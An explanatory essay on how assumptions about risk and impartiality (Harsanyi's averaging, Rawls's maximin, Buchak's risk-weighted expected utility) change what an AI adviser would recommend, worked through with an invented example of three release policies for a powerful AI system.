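# How assumed risk attitudes determine what an impartial AI recommends

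## From many people's prospects to one recommendation

Social choice theory studies how to combine the preferences or interests of many people into a single ranking of options. Economists developed it with voters, committees and governments in mind. It now also applies to AI systems, because people ask them for advice that affects more than one person, and those affected rarely all want the same thing. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats AI alignment, usually understood as making AI systems respect human preferences, as a social choice problem, because a model must combine conflicting preferences before it can select an option.

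An aggregator is any such procedure, human or machine, that takes the prospects of many people (what each of them stands to get from each policy, and with what chance) and returns one ranking of the policies. It is impartial if it ignores who is who. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) states the requirement exactly: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of well-being, they are equally good. This excludes favouritism towards friends, compatriots or paying customers, but surprisingly little else. If Ann and Bob swap levels of well-being, neither the total nor the lower of the two levels changes. A rule that maximises the total and a rule that maximises the lowest level are therefore both impartial, even though they often rank policies differently.

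The disagreement appears even in small decisions that people hand to language models. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models two users' ratings of five options and asked for one joint choice. In one case, the first user rated options A to E at 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second rated them at 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. Option C has the highest total, ten, but gives the first user a 1. Option D totals eight and gives each user a 4. When left to pick a reasonable method themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

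Across 1,200 conflicts of this sort, when the users said nothing about the method, the models went straight to a recommendation 93 to 98 percent of the time. On artificial ratings, GPT chose the option with the highest total in 95.5 percent of cases and Claude did in 43.9 percent. On real film ratings, the figures were 55.6 and 26.9 percent. All three models applied either rule perfectly once Du named it, so they could do the arithmetic. But none had a settled policy, since between 8 and 20 percent of the choices changed when the same prompt was repeated.

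Although none of those ratings involves chance, the veil of ignorance connects rules for combining people's interests to attitudes to risk. In this thought experiment, someone chooses for a society without knowing which person in it they will be. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both reasoned this way, but Harsanyi concluded that a society should maximise average utility, and Rawls that it should do the best it can for its worst-off members. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes these as competing interpretations of the same thought experiment. Much of the difference comes from the rule each of them used for choosing under uncertainty.

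### Utility and the rules for choosing

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for someone, or how strongly they prefer it. One standard way to measure it uses gambles. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, you like bananas most and coconuts least, with strawberries in between. If the banana has a utility of 1 and the coconut 0, and a strawberry for certain is worth as much to you as a coin toss between the two, the strawberry's utility is 0.5. If you would swap the strawberry for a 20 percent chance of the banana and an 80 percent chance of the coconut, its utility is at most 0.2. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different zeros and units to describe the same temperatures.

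The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A coin toss between the banana, worth 1, and a strawberry worth 0.5 has an expected utility of 0.75. Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcome, so the toss counts for 0.5 and ranks below a guaranteed apple worth 0.6.

An extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so money and consumption are not the same as utility. Economists usually describe this with a curve, u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of c when γ equals 1. The parameter γ (gamma) is the curvature, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 0 the curve is a straight line. At γ = 1 each doubling of consumption adds the same utility, so a rise from $10,000 to $20,000 is worth as much as a rise from $20,000 to $40,000.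 Economists call γ the coefficient of relative risk aversion, because an expected-utility maximiser with a curved utility function turns down fair bets in money.

The more such a person dislikes a bet's risk, the lower its certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount they value exactly as much as the bet. A coin toss between living on $10,000 and living on $40,000 has an average of $25,000. Its certainty equivalent is also $25,000 at γ = 0, but falls to $20,000 at γ = 1 and $16,000 at γ = 2.

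All this assumes that the chooser has probabilities. Under risk, she knows them. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* also counts cases where she deems it suitable to act as if she knew them. Under ambiguity, she doesn't know the probabilities, or knows only their bounds. Drawing from an urn of 51 red and 49 white balls involves risk, while drawing from an urn of 100 red and white balls in unknown proportion involves ambiguity. Many writers follow the economist Frank Knight in calling ambiguity "uncertainty", a word that others use for both risk and ambiguity.

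### Three policies for one AI system

Suppose a government asks an AI adviser what to do about a powerful new AI system. The government could permit open release, require a staged release, or impose a moratorium. The population consists of five groups of equal size, and the adviser knows how each group would fare under each option. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Average | Minimum |
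|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 20 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 120 | 70 | 20 |
| Staged release | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Moratorium | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The table shows a distribution, with nothing random in it. But a chooser behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone. Since the groups are equally large, she has a one in five chance of landing in each, so every row is a lottery for her. Open release gives her a utility of 20, 50, 70, 90 or 120, each with probability one fifth. Its expected utility is (20 + 50 + 70 + 90 + 120)/5 = 70, which is the average across the groups. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state the underlying idea as a principle: one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when a rational and sympathetic observer, with an equal chance of taking anyone's place, would find it at least as preferable.

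That chooser recommends open release if she maximises expected utility. If she follows maximin, she looks only at the last column and recommends the moratorium, even though her beliefs about the facts are the same.

Compared with the moratorium, open release takes 25 points from group 1 and gives the other four groups 150 points between them. Expected utility ranks open release above the moratorium, but maximin ranks the moratorium above both open release and staged release, even though staged release would take only 5 points from group 1 and give the other groups 80.

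Both rules require comparisons between people. Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that adding up utilities requires comparing gains and losses across people, whereas maximin requires comparing levels. (He also notes that for a fixed population, maximising the sum is equivalent to maximising the average.) Suppose we add 30 to every figure in group 1's column of the table, as if that group had measured from a different zero. All three averages rise by 6 and keep their order, but the minima become 50, 50 and 45, and the moratorium falls from first place under maximin to last. Changing the unit can reorder the averages. If we multiply group 1's figures by ten, staged release overtakes open release by 132 to 106. So an adviser who uses either rule has already taken a position on how one person's utility compares with another's. In this example all five groups share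 one scale.

The figures are utilities, so they already include curvature. The income behind group 5's 120 might be many times the income behind group 4's 90. An adviser who marks down open release for its wide spread because money matters less to the rich has counted the same fact twice.

The verdict would depend on γ if the figures were consumption in thousands of dollars. With γ = 1, an expected-utility maximiser behind the veil would value open release as highly as a sure 59.7 and staged release as highly as a sure 58.3. At γ = 2 the values are 48.2 and 56.5, so staged release ranks first. The moratorium ranks first only once γ exceeds about 14. Anyone who receives such a recommendation therefore needs to know what the figures measure.

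### Four attitudes that share the name of caution

Someone who prefers staged release or the moratorium will probably call it the cautious choice. "Cautious" can refer to at least four attitudes, which need to be treated differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of risk aversion using two coffee drinkers. Both would rather have one cup for certain than a coin toss between no cups and two. The first cannot tolerate more than one cup, so a second is worth nothing to her. Her caution comes from the curvature of her utility function, and expected utility theory can describe it. The second drinker enjoys a second cup as much as the first, but she wants a guaranteed minimum and would risk it only for a very large upside. Her utility function is linear, and her caution comes from the weight she gives to the chances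 of doing better or worse. If she maximised expected utility, she would be indifferent between the sure cup and the toss. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is designed to accommodate preferences like hers.

Curvature also explains everyday caution about small sums poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If an expected-utility maximiser would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110, whatever her wealth, she must also turn down a toss between losing $1,000 and winning any amount, however large. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse every version of the large one, so something other than curvature must explain their caution. The figures in the three-policy example already include curvature, so a chooser behind the veil who still prefers staged release for fear of ending up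 in group 1 is weighting probabilities.

Dislike of unknown odds is a separate attitude. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (Peres 2021) illustrates it with the two urns described above, one with 51 red and 49 white balls and the other with an unknown mix. When people are offered $10 for drawing a red ball, many choose the known urn, and when they are offered $10 for a white ball, many choose the known urn again. No single estimate of the unknown urn can justify both choices, because the first requires its chance of giving a white ball to be above 49% and the second requires that chance to be below 49%. The curvature of people's utility for money doesn't explain the pattern, because the prize is always $10. A fixed way of weighting probabilities doesn't explain it either, because if the known urn offers better odds on one colour, the unknown urn offers better odds on the other.

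This attitude plays no role in the three-policy example because the veil fixes the chance of joining each group at one in five. Without fixed chances, the chooser could assign equal probabilities because she has no reason to do otherwise, which Peres identifies as Harsanyi's approach, or she could adopt a rule made for unknown odds.

Priority to the worse off is the view that a benefit has more moral weight the worse off its recipient is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare two people with five units of well-being each to a pair in which one has ten and the other has none. The totals are equal, but if the moral value of a person's well-being is its square root, the equal outcome scores 4.5 and the unequal one 3.2. The view involves no gambling, and somebody could hold it and still bet freely with her own well-being. It also doesn't always favour the safer-looking policy. If we treat the figures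 in the policy table as levels of well-being and add up their square roots, open release still leads staged release by 40.4 to 38.5.

*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people treat risk to themselves differently from inequality among others, using choices made by 300 people in Britain. In one set of choices, participants imagined a medical decision and chose between a middling life for certain and a gamble on a better or a worse one. In another set, the same people acted as policymakers and chose between equal lives for everybody and a policy that would help some and harm others. The instructions said that the policy would also affect the participant, in a way they could not foresee.

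If the veil turned inequality into ordinary risk, the two sets of answers should have matched. They were correlated, at 0.62. But after the researchers excluded gambles that involved death, 79 percent of participants were averse to personal risk, 87 percent were averse to inequality, and 73 percent were more averse to inequality than to personal risk.

Cooper and colleagues then calculated something close to a certainty equivalent for the whole United Kingdom, the level of life satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. Average life satisfaction was 7.45 out of 10. The equivalent level was 6.99 using the average of participants' utility curves for personal risk, 6.53 using the average of their curves for inequality, and 5.69 using the median curve for inequality. An adviser that learned how cautious to be from the risks people accept for themselves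 would therefore give up less average satisfaction for equality than the same people would as policymakers.

These numbers mix two of the four attitudes. The gambles included odds as low as one in a million, and the utility curves assume that participants took such odds at face value. When the researchers corrected for the overweighting of small chances found in an earlier experiment, the reductions from 7.45 shrank from between 0.46 and 1.76 points to between 0.30 and 0.74. Some of the apparent curvature may therefore be probability weighting, although the correction extrapolates far beyond the odds that the earlier experiment tested.

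Whether an adviser to society should be more cautious than the people it advises is a separate, contested question. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) shows that one of Harsanyi's axioms rules out this extra caution. Under the axiom, if a gamble affects only one person's money, society must be exactly as averse to it as that person is. The paper therefore rejects the axiom, arguing that people who act for society should take more care than they do in their private affairs.

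## Harsanyi against Rawls: the average or the worst off

Harsanyi set out his argument in two papers published in 1953 and 1955. Rawls published a first version of his own in 1957 and developed it at length in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) reviews that book, restates his model and attacks Rawls's.

### An equal chance of being anyone

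Harsanyi starts by distinguishing personal preferences from moral ones. Someone who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it, and would be a minor official under socialism, has a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems without knowing his place in either.

In the model, society has n members. The chooser assumes that under each system he has the same probability, 1/n, of taking the place of the best-off member, the second-best-off member, and so on down to the worst-off. He would take over that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. (To judge whether a student dormitory should serve a lot of fish, Harsanyi remarks, you have to ask whether the students like fish.) Finally, he maximises expected utility. If uᵢ(x) is the utility of person i under system x, the value he puts on x is

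V(x) = (1/n)u₁(x) + (1/n)u₂(x) + … + (1/n)uₙ(x)

In Harsanyi's argument, the impartial chooser's expected utility is the average utility of the members of society, so he always prefers the system with the higher average. Harsanyi thought that weighting everyone equally needed no further ethical assumption. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his statement that, for the chooser, the mean of all utilities "gives the actuarial value of his uncertain prospects".

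Rawls objected that an expectation built from many people's preferences does not belong to any one chooser. Harsanyi answered that the same psychological laws apply to everyone, so anyone with your biology and life history would presumably have your utility function. Comparing two people's utilities then means comparing two conditions that one person might be in. He admitted that people often get such comparisons wrong, but pointed out that they make them whenever they decide which friend needs their time more.

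The figure 1/n has two possible justifications. It could be an estimate based on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when no information favours any possibility. Or it could express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight from the outset. Harsanyi accepts both, but the first can be challenged for lacking evidence, while the second needs a moral defence.

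The 1955 paper also contains an argument that does without the veil. As Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, this aggregation theorem has three premises. The ranking of prospects for each individual obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. So does the overall ranking, which says which prospects are better all things considered. And if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for somebody. From these premises it follows that, with suitable scales for the individual utilities, the overall ranking orders prospects by

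V(L) = Σᵢ Σₓ p(x)uᵢ(x)

where p(x) is the probability that prospect L leads to outcome x. In words, we work out each person's expected utility and add the results.

The argument depends largely on two of the axioms, independence and continuity, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state in plain language. Independence means that if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both leaves their order unchanged. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Maximin violates continuity because it ranks any gamble with a chance of C, however small, below B. According to *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, continuity also implies that no good is infinitely more valuable than another. Rawls gives basic liberties absolute priority over economic gains, so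 he has a moral reason to reject continuity.

Egalitarians have a reason to reject the premise about what is good for everyone. Suppose a coin toss gives either Ann or Bob ten units of well-being and leaves the other with none. A different toss gives both of them ten or both of them none. Each person has an even chance of ten either way, so the premise implies that the two prospects are equally good. Somebody who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the second toss, because Ann and Bob end up equally well off whichever way it lands.

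The theorem doesn't guarantee equal weights either. Each person's utility has its own arbitrary unit, and if we measure everyone's well-being on a common scale, the formula may count Ann's twice as heavily as Bob's. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's premises establish only this weighted form of utilitarianism. Equal weights require impartiality as a further premise.

### Rawls's case for the worst off

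Rawls calls the choice behind the veil the original position. The parties to it don't know their talents, their social position or what they want from life. They must agree, once and for all, on principles for the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. Rawls argues that they would put equal basic liberties first and, for social and economic inequalities, adopt the difference principle, which judges institutions by how well the least advantaged do under them.

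Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances and did not think it was sensible in general. He illustrated it with three decisions whose gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars, depend on circumstances nobody controls. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
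| 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.3 |
| 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.3 |

Maximin picks decision 3, but so does someone who assigns the three circumstances equal probabilities and maximises expected money. The two rules pick different decisions only when circumstance 1 is unlikely enough. If circumstances 2 and 3 are equally likely, decision 2 has a higher expected value than decision 3 once the probability of circumstance 1 drops below about 21 percent. Rawls's example therefore shows what maximin does without showing why anyone should prefer it to expected value.

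Rawls based his argument on three features that he thought the original position has to an extreme degree. One is that the parties have no basis for probabilities. Nothing they know about their society supports the figure 1/n, and Rawls held that they should not base such an important decision, which they must be able to justify to their descendants, on a number derived only from ignorance.

Rawls also argued that people behind the veil of ignorance have little to gain above the minimum they can guarantee. His principles secure their liberties and a satisfactory standard of living, and he doubted that they would risk these for more money.

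The remaining feature is that the alternatives have outcomes the parties could not accept. Rawls suggests that the greatest average utility might, under some conditions, require serfdom or slavery. He imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery maximises average happiness in their society, and that he himself would have agreed to the average principle behind the veil, even at the risk of being a slave. Rawls thinks the right reply is that the parties would have refused, because they must be able to keep their agreement however things turn out, and people who gambled away their freedom probably could not. He does not think it would help to reply that nobody ever made such an agreement, since his own theory also relies on a hypothetical one.

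Once the last two features are restated in terms of utility, they no longer favour maximin in particular. Suppose the guaranteed minimum is worth 100, the best possible outcome 101 and the intolerable one 0. An expected-utility maximiser will gamble only if the chance of the intolerable outcome is below about 1 percent. Her caution comes entirely from the shape of her utility function. Of the three features, only the lack of probabilities gives her a reason to abandon expected utility. Rawls would resist the restatement, because the parties don't know what they value and so can't assign utilities. They instead compare primary goods, such as liberties, income and wealth, which people want whatever else they want.

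Rawls denied that he had made the parties timid by temperament. The veil hides their attitudes to risk from them, so they don't know whether they are cautious or bold. Rawls claimed that anyone in that position, whatever their actual attitude, would have good reason to choose as if they were averse to risk.

Rawls later set out to defend the difference principle, his maximin criterion for distribution, without relying on the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the criterion and the rule "two very different things". An objection to the rule may therefore not count against the difference principle.

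### Harsanyi's counterexamples

In Harsanyi's best-known example, a New Yorker has two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but she would have to fly there the next day. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, which is worse than being stuck in a poor job, so maximin requires her to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is.

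Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Chicago job is worth 1, the New York job 0.9 and death 0. An expected-utility maximiser goes to Chicago if the chance of a crash is below 10 percent. A follower of maximin stays in New York even if the chance is one in ten million, and goes only if it is exactly zero. Harsanyi adds that someone who followed this rule could never cross a street.

Rawls could agree with all of this. The chance of a crash is fairly well known, and the New Yorker has a great deal to gain, so the case lacks two of the features he thought made maximin reasonable. Harsanyi replies that maximin leads to good decisions only where maximizing expected utility would lead to the same or nearly the same ones, and that it leads to worse decisions whenever the two differ substantially.

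He also denied that anyone can do without probabilities. Suppose you are offered a free choice between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins the next election and one that pays $100 if she loses. Whichever you choose, you act as if that outcome were at least as likely as the other. Harsanyi argued that a follower of maximin likewise acts as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly certain, which is an absurd estimate of one's chance of being the worst-off person in society.

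People can follow maximin without exaggerating any probability. Suppose bet X pays 10 if it rains, bet Y pays 10 if it stays dry, and each pays nothing otherwise, while Z pays 4 in any weather. Maximin picks Z, but no probability of rain justifies that choice, because either X or Y always has an expected payoff of at least 5. As Peres puts it, maximin is a rule for selecting actions and does not assign probabilities. Harsanyi can still object that choosing Z breaks the axioms of rationality, but then the argument depends on those axioms.

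His other cases concern the difference principle itself. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while Patient B has terminal cancer and would gain a few more months from the drug. Harsanyi says that the difference principle gives the drug to B, who is less fortunate, although the drug would do A far more good.

The case is less clear than Harsanyi suggests. Whoever goes without the drug dies now. If we count only the time each patient has left, the worst-off person has none under either choice, so the two choices tie under maximin. Harsanyi notes that Rawls favoured a version that breaks ties by the position of the next-worst-off person. Under that version, A would get the drug, because A would live a normal lifespan and B only a few months. Harsanyi's verdict that maximin gives the drug to B requires that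 dying now would leave B worse off than it would leave A, perhaps because the cancer has already made B's life worse.

Harsanyi's education case avoids this complication. Society has spare resources that it cannot divide. It can either teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or give remedial training to someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces. The person with the disability is worse off either way, so the difference principle gives him the resources. It would do so even if the training were so expensive that many others had to go without higher education.

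According to Harsanyi, Rawls accepted results like these because he thought that sacrificing one person's interests for a greater total treats that person merely as a means, which Kant forbade. Harsanyi found this strained, because refusing someone resources he has no prior right to isn't using him. Even if it were, refusing the mathematician for the sake of a trivial benefit to somebody else would be a worse offence.

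In 1974 Rawls answered that maximin did not apply to doctors and universities because it is "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi thought this a remarkably weak defence, because the examples are easy to scale up. A country must decide whether its health service should favour the patients who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill, and the choice affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked whether morality changes above a certain number of people, and what would determine that number.

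That rules out a limit based on numbers, but Rawls also limited the difference principle by subject matter. He meant it for the basic structure, the institutions that shape people's prospects from birth. He considered an extreme case in which one option yields either nothing or n, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin always picks the second option, because it guarantees at least 1/n. When n is a million, that means giving up a possible million to secure a millionth. Rawls granted that following the rule becomes irrational at some point, but he thought such choices would not arise in a society with equal liberties and open positions. That claim is empirical, and Harsanyi's health service is evidence against it if health care belongs to the basic structure.

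Both theories have trouble with saving for future generations. Technological progress will probably make later generations richer anyway, so the difference principle implies that the present one should save nothing for them. Harsanyi complains that Rawls avoids this conclusion only by making the otherwise self-interested parties care about their descendants. The economist Frank Ramsey calculated in 1928 that utilitarianism, by contrast, could require saving well over half of national income. Harsanyi replies that Ramsey overstated how much future people would gain from higher incomes, partly because new technology can make investments worthless, as the railways did to the canals.

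Harsanyi found maximin useful as an approximation. An economist who studies income tax by asking what is best for the poorest needs few comparisons between people and no exact utility function for money. If such a study puts the highest marginal rate at 50 percent, a utilitarian can conclude that the right rate is no higher, and probably a little lower.

### What the utilities measure

The numbers in Harsanyi's formulas are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Like the fruit utilities described earlier, they come from a person's choices between gambles. Rawls objected that they express a taste for gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that they show how much things matter to people. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he must value the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. A student who would run serious risks to go to university shows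 how badly she wants to go, and Harsanyi saw nothing wrong with counting that in her favour.

Another explanation is that the man enjoys risk, or weights small chances too heavily. Harsanyi's method treats all of these as strength of desire.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark developed this worry into an objection to the theorems. Suppose we could measure a woman's welfare directly, from 0 to 100, and she valued a sure 25 as much as a coin toss between 0 and 100. The utilities that fit her choices could then be the square roots of her welfare, so that 25 has a utility of 5, halfway between 0 and 10. Now take two societies, each made up of two people like her. In one, their welfare levels are 100 and 0, and in the other, both are at 36. The unequal society has more total welfare (100 against 72), but the equal society has more total utility (12 against 10).

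Harsanyi's formula favours the equal society, whereas a classical utilitarian such as Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to add up welfare itself, would favour the unequal one. In this example the formula gives priority to the worse off, even though priority is not among its premises. To reach Bentham's conclusion, Harsanyi must assume that the utilities derived from gambles also measure welfare, and Sen and Weymark argued that he had given no reason to think so. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the problem to the theory of utility itself. On his and Sen's view the theory is ordinal, so its numbers only record an order of preference, but utilitarianism needs numbers whose differences are meaningful.

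Sen defended a separate measure of welfare in 1976 with an imaginary dialogue, which Greaves quotes. Sen's stand-in says that his welfare numbers come from introspection, and supposes that his opponent's do too. Harsanyi never accepted that there was a problem. In a 1977 rejoinder, he said that Sen would have us use the utilities derived from gambles to decide every policy while refusing to call them welfare, and dismissed this as a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

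Greaves largely sides with Harsanyi. Earlier utilitarians could say which of two lives was better, but she thinks their term "well-being" was vague about how much better, so several scales fitted what they meant. Harsanyi proposed a way to choose one, and then showed that, given his premises, utilitarianism was true on that scale. She therefore regards the objection as a dispute about words.

If Greaves is right, Harsanyi's claim to have defended utilitarianism survives, but his theorem still applies only to utilities inferred from choices between gambles. The user ratings that Du gave to three language models, for example, did not come from such choices, so Harsanyi's argument gives no reason to add them up. It also gives no reason to add up life satisfaction ratings from surveys, since the utilities that Cooper and colleagues inferred from gambles did not rise in proportion to those ratings.

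### Impersonality and reciprocity

Peres treats the whole dispute as a disagreement about choice under ignorance, with Harsanyi relying on the principle of indifference and Rawls on maximin. Moehler (2018) rejects that reading in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, arguing that the two thought experiments represent different moral ideals. Harsanyi's represents impersonality, because the chooser considers everyone's utility without attachment to a particular life. Rawls's represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality among separate people. On this view, Rawls left out equal probabilities for a moral reason. If one chooser may turn out to be anybody, a loss in one life and a gain in another become bad and good luck for the same person, but in a real society they fall on different people.

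Rawls's book contains an argument that fits this reading and involves no gambling. The parties begin with an equal division, since nobody has grounds to expect more or accept less. They then allow inequalities that make everyone better off than equality would. In the earlier example of three AI policies, the moratorium gives every group 45 points, and either kind of release would take group 1 below 45. An adviser who reasons from reciprocity can recommend the moratorium because a release would make group 1 lose so that the others could gain, even if she has no fear of ending up in group 1.

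Both men wrote things that support Moehler. Harsanyi said that his equal probabilities could be a moral principle, and Rawls insisted in 1974 that his criterion did not depend on a rule for uncertainty. But the choice of decision rule still matters once someone has accepted Harsanyi's set-up, as it did for the three AI policies. Moehler's ideals explain why Rawls refused to set the problem up as a lottery, but not how cautious someone who has accepted the lottery should be.

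### A machine told only to be impartial

A developer who only tells an AI adviser to be impartial has ruled out favouritism but has not chosen between these theories. If the adviser follows Harsanyi, it recommends the policy with the highest average utility, even when the worst-off group loses. To do this, it needs utilities on a common scale and probabilities for each policy's outcomes. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* notes that Harsanyi's theorem applies only when those probabilities are objective or agreed. If experts dispute how likely a new technology is to cause a disaster, the adviser can still average over its own best estimates, but it can no longer cite the theorem in support.

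Rawls rejected maximin as a rule for every conflict, so an adviser that follows him would apply the difference principle only to questions about the basic structure of society. It would not use the principle to decide which of two hospital patients should get a drug or where a group of friends should eat. If asked about a tax system or a constitution, it would first check that every option respects the basic liberties, and then compare the options by the primary goods the least advantaged would have. It would have trouble judging the three AI policies from the table alone, because the figures are utilities and don't show anyone's liberties.

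Better decision theory would help the machine handle the probabilities. But if Moehler is right, it would not settle whether one group's gain can make up for another group's loss, and the developer would have to decide this before the machine could rank the policies.

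## Buchak's rule between the average and the worst off

A chooser behind the veil could worry more about the worst positions than Harsanyi's chooser does, without ignoring all the others as maximin does. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rule for people with this attitude. Much of its appeal comes from a problem about gambles that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give a version with a small benefit and a large one:

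| Option | 98% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | Small | Small |
| B | Small | Large | Nothing |
| C | Nothing | Small | Small |
| D | Nothing | Large | Nothing |

Many people would choose A over B, because A is a sure thing and B might leave them with nothing. The same people would choose D over C, because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the large benefit.

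Nobody who maximises expected utility can make both choices. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of the small benefit s and that of the large benefit L. Choosing A over B requires s to be greater than 0.98s + 0.01L, so L must be less than 2s. Choosing D over C requires 0.01L to be greater than 0.02s, so L must be more than 2s. A curved utility function doesn't remove this contradiction, since curvature only changes the values of s and L. The two choices differ only in the 98% column, where both options in each pair give the same result. The independence axiom behind Harsanyi's theorem implies that such a column should not affect which option people choose. Defenders of the axiom conclude that people who choose A and D are making a mistake, whereas Buchak thinks they can be rational.

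### How the rule works

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, treats a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements. Suppose the outcomes, ranked from worst to best, have utilities u₁ to uₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

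Each difference in utility is the improvement from one outcome to the next better one, and the sum inside r is the probability of getting at least the better outcome. The risk function r turns this probability into a weight on the improvement. It must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises.

If r(p) = p, the rule is expected utility. The formula then adds u₂ with weight p₂ + … + pₙ and subtracts it with weight p₃ + … + pₙ, which leaves a weight of p₂. Every other outcome is also weighted by its probability, so behind the veil the result is the average. If r(p) is 0 for every probability below 1, only u₁ remains, and the rule is maximin. Higher powers of p lie in between and approach maximin as the power grows. With r(p) = p², for example, an improvement with a 50 percent chance of happening counts for a quarter of its size.

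This function permits both of the Allais choices. Option A is worth s and option B is worth 0.9801s + 0.0001(L − s), so A is better if L is less than 200s. Option D is worth 0.0001L and option C is worth 0.0004s, so D is better if L is more than 4s. Anyone who values the large benefit at between 4 and 200 times the small one will choose A and D.

Buchak regards r as a third ingredient of rational choice, alongside utilities and probabilities. It describes how far someone will trade outcomes in bad scenarios against outcomes in good ones. The economist John Quiggin had earlier proposed a theory with the same mathematical form, but he interpreted the weights as optimistic or pessimistic beliefs and saw no reason to use them in social choice. An adviser to society shouldn't exaggerate a known probability, but Buchak's chooser cares more about the bad cases while still getting the probabilities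 right.

Someone who never drives because of the small risk of an accident can satisfy all the formal conditions on r. Buchak calls such a person coherent but unreasonable, and compares her to somebody with consistent but bizarre values. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, notes that instrumental rationality alone doesn't determine whether the parties behind the veil should use expected utility, maximin or Buchak's rule.

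### A different winner among the three policies

The earlier example compared open release, staged release and a moratorium for a powerful AI system. Expected utility favoured open release and maximin favoured the moratorium. The values below are this report's own calculation from that example's invented figures, not Buchak's.

| Risk function | Open release | Staged release | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
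| r(p) = p (the average) | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| r(p) = p² | 50.8 | 52.0 | 45 |
| r(p) = p⁵ | 31.6 | 44.2 | 45 |
| r(p) = 0 below certainty (maximin) | 20 | 40 | 45 |

Under open release, the chooser gets at least 20. She has an 80 percent chance of at least 30 more, a 60 percent chance of a further 20, a 40 percent chance of another 20 and a 20 percent chance of a final 30. With r(p) = p², the total is 20 + 0.64 × 30 + 0.36 × 20 + 0.16 × 20 + 0.04 × 30 = 50.8. Staged release starts from 40, and its smaller improvements add 12 after weighting, for a total of 52. It therefore ranks first under Buchak's rule, although it does not under Harsanyi's rule or maximin.

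The same calculation weights each group by its rank. The worst-off group gets 36 percent of the total weight, and the next four get 28, 20, 12 and 4 percent. Averaging would give each group 20 percent.

If r(p) = pᵏ, open release ranks highest up to a k of about 1.85, staged release from there to about 4.4, and the moratorium beyond that. Someone with a k of 1.85 values a coin toss between 0 and 100 units of utility as highly as a sure 28, and someone with a k of 4.4 values it as highly as a sure 5. So few people would recognise in themselves the caution needed to favour the moratorium, but reasonable people could disagree about whether to be cautious enough to prefer staged release to open release.

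### Choosing for a stranger

Buchak uses the rule to argue that benefits to worse-off people should count for more. Like Harsanyi, she assumes that the chooser behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone and can compare people's utilities. She doesn't argue for either assumption here. Her chooser maximises risk-weighted expected utility, but reasonable people have different risk functions, so Buchak needs a reason to pick one.

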